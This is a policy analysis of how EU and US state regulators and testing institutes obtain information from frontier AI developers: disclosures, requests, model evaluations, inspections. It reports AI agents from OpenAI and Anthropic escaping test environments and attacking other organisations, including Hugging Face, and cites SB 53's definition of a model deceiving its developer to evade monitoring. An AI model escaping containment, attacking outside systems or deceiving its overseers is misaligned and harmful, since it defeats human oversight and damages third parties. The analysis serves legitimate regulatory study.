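# What AI Regulators Can See Inside Frontier AI Developers Under Current Law

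## What regulators need to know and how they can learn it

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on the makers of such models since August 2025, and California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has done so since January 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois start on 1 January 2027. Britain and the United States also run government institutes that test models when a developer agrees to it. The laws require a developer to write down how it manages dangerous capabilities, publish part of that, and send part of it to a public office. How well these laws work depends a good deal on what the office can find out without relying on the company's word.

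### What only the company knows

Regulators of ordinary products get much of their information from customers who complain, researchers who buy the products and take them apart, and competitors who point out faults. The same is true for AI models on public sale. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that these signals disappear when a company keeps a model to itself, and that governments then learn only what the company chooses to disclose. This affects regulators' access to five kinds of facts.

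A government that wants a developer to delay a launch or add a safeguard needs to know what the model can do before its release. A developer may work with a model for weeks or months before selling it. During that time, only the developer's staff and the people they invite know whether the model can break into a protected network or talk a novice through making a pathogen. After release, anyone with an account can test it.

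Developers publish some test results, usually in documents called system cards. Readers can learn little from a score unless they know which version of the model the company tested, which tests it ran but did not report, and how hard its testers tried to draw out the ability. A model that fails a task at first may succeed when testers spend more time on it.

Internal use means a developer's use of a model inside the company, before release or without any release. Kwon and Casper describe companies running "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and giving models powers that no customer's model has, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so this kind of use will probably grow. Internal models also change without the fixed versions that customers expect. In one of Kwon and Casper's examples,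 a company assesses a system in January, then spends February fine-tuning it daily and connecting it to new tools. By March the assessment may describe a system that no longer exists, even though no single change was big enough to trigger a new disclosure under the company's own criteria.

A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Few people besides the company's security staff know whether the weights are well protected.

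Incidents can be just as hard to see from outside. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, counts it as a critical safety incident when a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises catastrophic risk. Such an incident may harm nobody, and the only evidence of it may be in the company's own logs.

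### Six routes to the information

Regulators can learn about a company through published statements, filed reports, answers to requests, model testing, inspection of records and premises, and a permanent presence at the company. These are ordered from most to least company control over what the government sees.

Regulators can read a company's published statements, as anyone can, but the company chooses the wording and timing and can leave out what it likes unless a law limits that choice. SB 53 limits it by listing ten subjects that a large developer's published safety framework must address and by banning materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The company still largely decides how much detail to give on each subject, and it may redact trade secrets and security matters.

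Filed reports go to a government office, often in confidence. For example, a drug company must send the US Food and Drug Administration its trial protocols and results before and during testing. The government sets the subject and the deadline, but the company writes the report. A company may tell an office things in confidence that it would never publish, but outside researchers then cannot spot mistakes. Mistakes are even harder to catch where the law requires only a summary, as it does in California and New York for the risks of internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the office must then take the company's description at face value, because the evaluation data and incident logs behind it stay with the company.

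With requests, the government chooses what to ask, as a tax office does when it asks for the receipts behind a deduction. In the EU, the European Commission, the EU's executive, does this through a formal letter called a request for information. The Commission's text of *Article 91* requires the letter to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information requested, set a deadline and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

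Requests are a weak tool because an official has to know what to ask for and whom to ask. Kwon and Casper go further and describe a circular problem in which a regulator needs facts about a company's computing power and models to show that a law applies to it, but cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. Their clearest example is a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and weights but would not alert it that a purely internal model existed. The problem seems real for that bill, but legislators can reduce it fairly easily by requiring companies to come forward. Providers in the EU must notify the Commission when they know that they are developing one of the most advanced models, as the European Commission explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*,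 and New York and Illinois will require large developers to register. Registration identifies the company but not its internal models, so part of the problem remains. A company that illegally keeps quiet may also go unnoticed for some time.

Testing a model gives the government its own evidence of what the model can do, so it doesn't have to rely on the company's claims. The company still provides the model, so much depends on whether testers get the version its staff use, whether the safeguards are on, and whether testers have more access than an ordinary interface allows. Even a very good test shows almost nothing about who uses the model inside the company or how well the company protects the weights.

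Inspection means examining a developer's records and premises directly, as a food inspector does in a restaurant kitchen. Test logs, security tickets and the minutes of the meeting that approved a launch are harder to tailor to a regulator than a report written for one. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists unannounced on-site inspections and entry to business premises among the powers of the EU's market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on the European market. However, an internal model may change a lot between inspections.

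Keeping inspectors on site permanently removes that gap. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this at nuclear facilities, and its inspectors have real-time access to monitoring data. A company under this arrangement controls very little of what inspectors see, and the inspectors learn what normal operation looks like, which makes it easier to recognise anything unusual. This is also the most expensive option, and inspectors who spend years at one company may come to share its outlook.

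AI oversight is usually compared to bank supervision, which combines most of these routes in one authority. Its examiners review a bank's records, systems and staff directly, and it can act on what they find. Anthropic cited bank supervision when it promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) objects that a bank's supervisor, unlike those evaluators, does not depend on the bank for its pay and can freeze a product after a series of warnings.

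### Five questions for every regime

A power on paper may be worth a great deal or almost nothing. Five questions bring out the difference.

1. Who may ask? In the EU the Commission itself sends requests, and its scientific panel of independent experts can prompt one. In California the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives the reports, while only the Attorney General can sue over a missing or false one.

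2. What must happen first? Some powers are available on any working day and others only after a finding or a consultation. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, to evaluate a model only after consulting the Board, which represents the member states. It must also have found the company's documents and answers insufficient for judging compliance, or be investigating a systemic risk. A preliminary dialogue with the company is optional.

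3. Does the power cover unreleased models? A lot turns on definitions. Laws on the pattern of product safety attach duties to the moment when a product reaches the market. SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party and then adds separate duties for internal use. It leaves open how much internal use counts as "extensive", a gap that Kwon and Casper also find in New York's law.

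4. What does refusal or a false answer cost? The European Commission's text of *Article 101* sets the ceiling at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of €20 billion, that makes €600 million. California's ceiling is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois will allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

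5. Can the government check the answer? Checking requires a second source, such as the raw data, a test of the government's own, an employee willing to talk, or an outside auditor of the kind that Illinois will require from 2028.

The last question probably matters most. A fine for false answers, however large, deters a company only if someone could tell that an answer was false.

### Regulators and testing institutes

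A regulator, such as the AI Office, can legally demand information, and a company that refuses faces a penalty. A testing institute has technical staff but no such power. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government testing institutes that examine models because developers agree to provide them. Since a developer can legally decline, it can bargain over which model the institute sees, when, and for how long. Cal OES fits neither category neatly. Developers must by law report to it, but SB 53 gives it no power to demand further documents or test a model.

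A regulator can have legal power without the technical skill to use it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the AI Office as badly short of resources, with a small unit for the riskiest models and few qualified outside evaluators to call on. It cites a recommendation by the policy organisation Pour Demain that the office should have at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The AI Act partly addresses the shortage by allowing the Commission to appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

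Voluntary cooperation also has some advantages. Engineers may talk more freely to people who cannot fine their employer, and an institute may get to see a model earlier than a regulator would. The Commission seems to partly agree. It gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 but still describes informal technical dialogues with developers as "a first tool of choice". However, a developer can withdraw its cooperation, perhaps when the government most needs it.

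### Who falls under each regime, and from when

Legislators have mostly set their thresholds by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many different tasks and that others can build into their products, has some duties. Extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, which Article 51 of the AI Act presumes above 10^25 operations. The American state laws start at 10^26, ten times higher, and count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore fall under the EU's stricter duties but none of the state laws.

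*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, confirms that all three state laws use the 10^26 computing threshold but reserve their heavier duties for "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller company that trains a model above the threshold must still report critical safety incidents, but it need not publish a safety framework or send in summaries about internal use.

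In December 2026, only the European and Californian laws are in force. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026 under California's default rule for new statutes. New York's governor signed the final version of that state's law in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor of Illinois signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). It takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the Illinois General Assembly's text of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* postpones the requirements for published frameworks and audits for another year.

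| Regime | Start | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties 2 August 2025; enforcement powers 2 August 2026 | All providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic-risk models, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Developers above 10^26 operations; most duties only with revenue above $500 million |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state |
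| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits 1 January 2028 | Same thresholds |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Already testing, by agreement | Developers that consent |
| General US federal investigative powers | In force before the AI laws | Companies within each agency's jurisdiction, with no computing threshold |

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute, but the exact figure comes from the developer's own records, so regulators rely partly on a company to determine whether a law covers it. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions that determine which companies and models the state's law covers, taking into account whether anyone other than the developer can verify that a company or model meets them.

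## European Union: documents, notifications and requests for information

Article 52 of the AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission of a new systemic-risk model within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. Companies reserve computing power for large training runs in advance, so a developer should often know before a run ends that its model will reach the threshold. The notification must contain enough information to show that the model meets it.

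A developer can argue in its notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative, which gives some protection against a company that does not notify it, provided someone else alerts the Commission to the model.

In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats anything a developer does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. The constantly changing internal model in Kwon and Casper's example would therefore not need a second notification.

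### What developers send and what they keep

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation covering the model's design, training, testing and data, and the computing power and energy used. For systemic-risk models, the documentation must also cover the provider's evaluation methods and results and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The provider keeps this documentation on file and gives it to the AI Office only on request, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Every provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

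Article 55 also requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack, and report serious incidents. Only incident reporting requires developers to send the AI Office information without being asked. The Act requires these reports "without undue delay", which leaves the number of days open to dispute.

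Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance, according to a Commission release in PubAffairs Bruxelles, *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Until then, the AI Office has little ground for demanding documents about these models, because a request must help it judge compliance. This delay probably matters little for frontier developers, who replace their best models every few months.

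### What the Code of Practice adds

The Code of Practice sets out specific documents and deadlines for meeting these general duties. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to systemic-risk models. Christoph lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and calls Meta the most prominent company that has not signed. Companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

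Signatories with a systemic-risk model write a safety and security framework setting out the risk levels they will accept, the tests they will use to measure them, the safeguards they will add at each level and the people responsible. They must confirm the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

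The second document, the model report, describes what a single model can do, how the company tested it, what outside evaluators found and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office should have it by the time the model goes on the market. A company can take up to 15 business days longer if it sends an interim report in the meantime and the office believes the company is acting in good faith. Companies must update the report when its reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

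The model report is much more informative than a published system card because the company can't redact it for commercial reasons. However, the AI Office receives it at about the same time as customers get the model. The Office doesn't approve launches, and by the time an official found a serious flaw in the report, the model would usually already be on sale.

For incidents, the Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed periods, which depend on the harm.

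| What happened | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The developer then updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and sends a final report within 60 days after that.

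These periods start when the developer learns that its model was involved, so they never start for incidents that the developer misses. This is a problem with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology policy, told Portuguese journalists in November 2026 that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

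### Why the AI Office starts with conversation

For the first year, the AI Office could not force anyone to answer. It held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a company's risk assessments with the company and suggest improvements. The European Commission says these dialogues will continue, and if anything intensify, now that it can compel answers. It reserves its formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough.

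There are sensible reasons for this. Only 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Assessing a frontier developer's tests also takes many exchanges, and an engineer on a call can clear up a misunderstanding in minutes, whereas a formal letter goes to the lawyers. A law-firm note on Mondaq advises companies to review every reply thoroughly before sending it, which is good advice for the company but slows the exchange.

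In a dialogue, however, the company decides what to volunteer. On the most natural reading of Article 101, its fine for misleading information applies only to answers to a formal request, so a company that gives a rosy account on a call risks much less. The public also sees nothing of these dialogues. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained about this after one of OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. It called Europe's response "silence", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*.

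Under the Commission's guidelines, as Christoph describes them, the Commission places more trust in companies that sign the Code, while others can expect more requests for information and must supply more detail. The Commission must also take Code commitments into account when it sets a fine. This arrangement is reasonable if signatories send full reports. If they don't, the AI Office will ask the fewest questions of the companies whose models matter most, since most of the big developers have signed.

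### How a formal request works

Article 91 allows the Commission to demand the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, plus any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. The second category is broad and would probably cover test logs, security records and the internal reports behind a launch decision. But the information must be relevant to compliance, so an official who wants to know how much of a company's research its models do would have to tie the question to a duty, such as the duty to assess systemic risks.

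Before sending a letter requesting information, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. The Act makes this optional, so a company can't insist on it or use it to delay the letter. The letter must include the items described earlier, from its legal basis to the possible fines. The legal basis matters most to the company's lawyers because it determines whether the company must answer.

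Under the European Commission's text of the article, the provider or its representative "shall supply the information requested". Lawyers may reply for a client, but the client remains fully responsible if the reply is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

A company that refuses a request, or answers it badly, faces the maximum fine of 3 percent or €15 million described earlier. Some published accounts understate this maximum. Christoph, for example, gives 1 percent or €7.5 million for failing an information request or denying access to a model. The European Commission's text of Article 101 sets the same maximum for both failures as for breaches of the Act itself. The lower figures come from Article 99(5), which, as the note on Mondaq explains, covers false information that companies give to national authorities and notified bodies, the private organisations that certify products. For a developer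 with sales of €20 billion, the mistake understates the maximum by €400 million.

A fine would still take time, because the Commission must first find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A separate regulation on these proceedings, including access to the file and time limits, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Article 101 also mentions periodic penalty payments, which normally build up for each day of delay, but does not clearly empower the Commission to impose them. A company determined to stall might therefore prefer to risk a single fine later.

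### Who can prompt the Commission to ask

The scientific panel is one of several outsiders that can prompt the Commission to seek information, and it can do so in two ways. Under Article 90 it can send the AI Office a qualified alert, which is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should count as a systemic-risk model. After informing the Board, the Commission may then use its powers to look into the matter. The panel can also ask the Commission to send a request for information on its behalf, if it substantiates the request and shows that the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work. The Commission does not have to agree, so the panel has no right to the documents.

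Downstream providers, the businesses that build products on someone else's model, can complain under Article 89 that the model's developer has broken the Act. They are well placed to notice missing documentation or a model that behaves differently from its description. They know very little about what happens inside the developer, and some will hesitate to report a supplier they depend on.

Employees know much more, and the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool for people who work with providers of AI systems or general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes this tool and a complaint tool for the general public, which covers AI systems that the office supervises but not the models underneath. EU law protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act, but this protection works through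 the laws of the member states, and it is unclear how much it would help an engineer whose employer and workplace are in California. Most frontier developers are American, so this may be the biggest weakness of the whistleblower channel.

Article 78 requires officials to protect any trade secrets, source code and other confidential business information that the Commission receives by these routes. They may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it. Companies would hand over much less without such a rule. But the rule also prevents independent researchers from reading a model report and pointing out that a test was too easy, so the AI Office has to find such flaws with its own staff and the experts it appoints.

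### The letters of August 2026

The Commission first used Article 91 within a month of gaining the power to enforce it, very probably on Monday 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A note on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late. In the interview behind Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which appeared on 26 August, Virkkunen said that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time "this week". The later date may come from her LinkedIn post about the requests, which she published that weekend.

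The letters dealt with two subjects. Some developers of the most advanced models received questions about safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how they protect their models, digitally and physically, against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. In October she added that the security questions covered whether companies run models in environments that the models can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

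The other letters, about training data and copyright, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received these letters. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, seems to have used the same figure for both subjects together, as quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026).

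Virkkunen said that not every provider received the security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. The copyright letters likewise went to companies that had not cooperated informally. Signing the Code did not guarantee an exemption. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that Virkkunen had confirmed that demands had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, and to several Chinese companies.

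### Did the companies have to answer?

Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and Regnier used nearly the same words when he declined to name the recipients. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it answers with false or misleading information. To force an answer, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. The AI Act provides the same two tools for AI systems that the AI Office supervises, under the rules around Article 75a, and the note on Mondaq confirms that a provider need not answer a simple request of that kind.

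For models, however, Article 91 provides for only one type of request, and the recipient must answer it. The Commission's published text, which marks the changes made by the July 2026 amendments, shows none to Article 91. Article 101 makes failure to comply with such a request punishable and does not mention any need for a prior decision. If the August letters cited Article 91, and the Commission has no other power to question a provider about its model in this way, the companies had to answer whatever the letters were titled. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament before August that requests would become mandatory once the powers took effect.

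Euractiv reports that companies are legally obliged to answer, but that the Commission follows up silence with a second request and can impose a fine only after that. This leaves some doubt about whether a company can be fined for ignoring the first request, though it may only describe how the Commission intends to behave, since regulators rarely fine anyone over a first unanswered letter. A company that ignored a "simple" request could also argue in court that the title made an answer seem optional. That argument looks weak against the wording of Article 91, and the Commission could easily avoid it by changing the title.

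Virkkunen said on 9 November that all the companies had replied and that her officials were analysing the answers, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*.

### The follow-up on the summer's incidents

The August questions were general and did not include a request for a full account of the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed over the summer, in which AI agents left their test environments and attacked other organisations. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told officials about the incidents before the news became public. The companies had also handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin, who relies on a Euronews report, the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and turned to formal requests.

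On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions. Virkkunen told the Portuguese journalists that it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. She said that incident reports arrived but didn't give a complete picture, and that her officials had learned of some cases from the press. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who date questions about the incidents to October. There may have been two rounds, or the sources may have been imprecise. Virkkunen's date is on the record and more specific.

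The first question in that list shows that, fifteen months after the reporting duty began, the Commission still had to ask two of the largest developers how many incidents they had had. A company can file each report on time and still leave officials without an overview, especially if it decides for itself which events are serious enough to report.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Earlier headlines about an EU "investigation" of the two companies were therefore slightly premature, since the Commission had not opened a formal case.

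### Models that never reach the EU market

Both companies could dispute whether the Act applies to these incidents. It covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based, but exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Some lawyers conclude that an incident during internal testing is outside the Act. If they are right, a developer could refuse to answer questions about the incident, because the Commission can only demand information that helps it assess compliance.

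A Commission official has taken a middle position, reported in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission won't apply the rules during the test phase, but it considers the Act applicable once a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Bloomberg's sources suggest the incidents could instead be treated as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

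The second argument seems stronger. Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use, and the mention of development would mean little if the duty began only at launch. The Act's recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding, also support this reading. They exempt a company's own model when it serves purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but add that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. The official's test, by contrast, depends on where the damage occurs, so a model that escaped and attacked only a company in Brazil might not meet it.

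Neither argument gives the AI Office regular information about internal models. The model report is due at launch, so a company that uses a powerful model in-house for a year and never sells it doesn't have to submit one. The Commission might know of the model from the Article 52 notification, and the company's safety framework may describe how it handles internal use. To learn more, officials would have to request information and be ready to defend the Commission's reading of the Act in court. If the escaped model was already on sale in the EU, the research exemption should be much less of an obstacle, because it covers only activity before a model reaches the market. This is probably why the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic which models were involved.

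## European Union: testing models and inspecting premises

The AI Act gives officials who doubt a company's written answers two other sources of evidence. Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a general-purpose model itself. Article 75a, which the EU added in July 2026, allows the office to enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. Officials mostly can't use both powers on the same case, because Article 92 applies to models and Article 75a applies to AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system, and Article 92 covers only the GPT models that power it.

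### When the AI Office may test a model

The AI Office may evaluate any general-purpose model to check whether its provider complies with the Act, but only if the documents and answers it has already demanded are insufficient. The Act doesn't define "insufficient", so a company that sends several thousand pages can argue that they contain the answer, and the office would then have to explain what is missing.

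The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks in the EU. This ground covers only systemic-risk models, but officials don't have to request information first or suspect a breach. The European Commission's text of Article 92 includes the words "in particular following a qualified alert from the scientific panel", so an alert is the typical trigger but not a condition. Frontier developers' best models almost certainly count as systemic-risk models, which makes this the more useful ground. For any model already on the EU market, the office could have used this ground as soon as its powers began in August 2026.

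In both cases the office must first consult the Board, which cannot veto an evaluation but could delay one. The Board held its tenth meeting on 18 November and expects to hold the next in early March, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). An evaluation that had to wait for a scheduled meeting could be delayed by more than three months. The office can presumably consult members in writing instead, and would have good reason to in an emergency.

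Before demanding access to a model, the office may hold a structured dialogue with the company about its internal testing, safeguards and procedures. This would often help officials, because they need to know which versions of a model exist before they can ask for the right one.

### What access officials can demand

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which connect customers' software to a model, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the details. Under this regulation the Commission demands access by a formal decision, so the doubts about the "simple" requests of August should not arise here. The decision must specify the technical means, the components, the conditions and the deadline. A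 company that refuses risks the same maximum fine as one that ignores a request for information.

Each kind of access on the regulation's list answers a different question:

- **API access** shows what the model does for customers. Testers can't always tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or whether its safeguards are hiding it.
- **Internal access** could include the "helpful-only" versions that companies run in-house.
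- **Weights** allow testers to retrain a copy and see how easily a thief could remove the safeguards. They also allow testers to study the model's internal workings.
- **Hosting infrastructure** is where officials could check a company's claims about digital security, which Article 55 requires it to maintain.
- **System state** is what the model is working with at a given moment, such as its instructions and memory. Testers may inspect and change it during an interaction.

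The regulation also states that access may include, among other things, every level of access that the company gives its own employees. On paper, this is about as much as a testing body could ask for. The main restriction is that the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so an official checking a copyright policy could hardly demand the weights. A company might also argue in court that the Act names source code but not weights, and that an implementing regulation can't add them. This argument would probably fail because the Act's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad.

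A company could also give testers access but still hinder them, for instance by offering a slow connection when testing an AI agent takes thousands of runs. The Commission may therefore set minimum requirements for performance, response time and volume, and the company must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. A developer would probably break this rule if testers wanted to measure a model's hacking ability and it gave them only a version trained to refuse hacking requests.

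The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as this is necessary to keep the evaluation sound and confidential. A company that could read the test questions might train the next version of its model to pass them, or work out what officials suspect. But switching off logs makes the company less secure, because it also uses them to notice intruders. If a hacker took over a tester's account while it had access to the weights, the company might not find out. The Commission will need good security of its own before it uses this power on a frontier model.

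A less noticed provision lets the Commission set how, and for how long, companies share information through APIs in real or near-real time. Officials could in principle use this to follow a model's behaviour for some weeks instead of testing it once, but it is unclear whether the Commission intends to.

### Who does the testing

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through a procurement procedure, or directly from the scientific panel. Direct appointment is probably the fastest. The panel has 60 members, according to the Commission. The Commission has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser to support work that includes testing and evaluating models.

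When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts with the company or another AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has evaluated models for the Commission before. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols. The company can object to an expert but can't block the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the objection proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert fails to meet the criteria.

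A past contract with a developer doesn't automatically exclude an evaluator. Christoph points out that few qualified outside evaluators exist. Those who test frontier models for a living mostly do it for frontier developers, so the Commission will have very few testers to choose from if it is strict about past contracts. If it is lenient, a firm that one developer paid in the spring could be testing that developer's competitor in the autumn.

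### Emergency measures and the company's rights

The Commission also needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the evaluation must have raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Without one, the Commission would have to rely on commitments that the company offers in a dialogue, which it can then make binding, or ask the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article does not explicitly require an evaluation for these last requests, but a recall without test results would be difficult to defend in court. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier mentioned recalls "in extreme cases" when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September.

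The implementing regulation adds interim measures for urgent cases. The Commission may order them before it opens formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest and the evidence at first sight points to a breach of the Act. It may prevent a company from making a model available on the market. This wording gives some support to the view that the Commission can act on a model before its release, though it could refer only to further sales of a model already on the market. A company might also question whether an implementing regulation can create this power, since Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures.

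Most of the company's procedural rights begin only when the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the step before a fine. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes, and can see the documents the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. The Commission shows the full file only to outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company names in advance. During the evaluation, the company can't see the file, so it doesn't learn who complained or what officials have found.

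These rules may cause problems for whistleblowers. The Commission promises to treat tips confidentially, but under the regulation anyone who voluntarily supplies documents for the proceedings agrees that the company may later get access to them. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, when disclosure would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the company's defence. An engineer who supplied internal messages would have to trust the Commission to use that exception.

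The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each request for documents or model access restarts the period, up to a maximum of ten years, not counting time in court. The Commission can also reopen a case that it closed based on incomplete or misleading information. A company could therefore still be fined in the 2030s for something it hid in 2026.

### Entering premises under Article 75a

The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. It also gave the AI Office inspection powers. Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* reproduces the text, under which officials may inspect remotely or on site and may:

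- enter the company's business premises, land or property in the EU;
- examine books, data and other material, whatever medium they are stored on;
- take copies;
- ask staff for oral or written explanations and record the answers;
- seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires.

Before an inspection, the AI Office must inform the market surveillance authority of the member state concerned. It must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection when it conducts it, but the article does not require advance warning. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Some national laws require a judge's permission for an inspection. The judge may check that the measures are neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not question whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file.

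The office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens an investigation. It can also order a company to give access to an AI system and explain it, and to keep all the data the office considers necessary for judging compliance. In an AI case, an order to keep data may be more useful than an inspection, since companies routinely delete logs.

These powers are strong, but they cover only the AI systems that the office supervises. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, these are mainly systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model. The office also supervises systems built into the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the exceptions, including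 systems for courts, police, border control and financial institutions.

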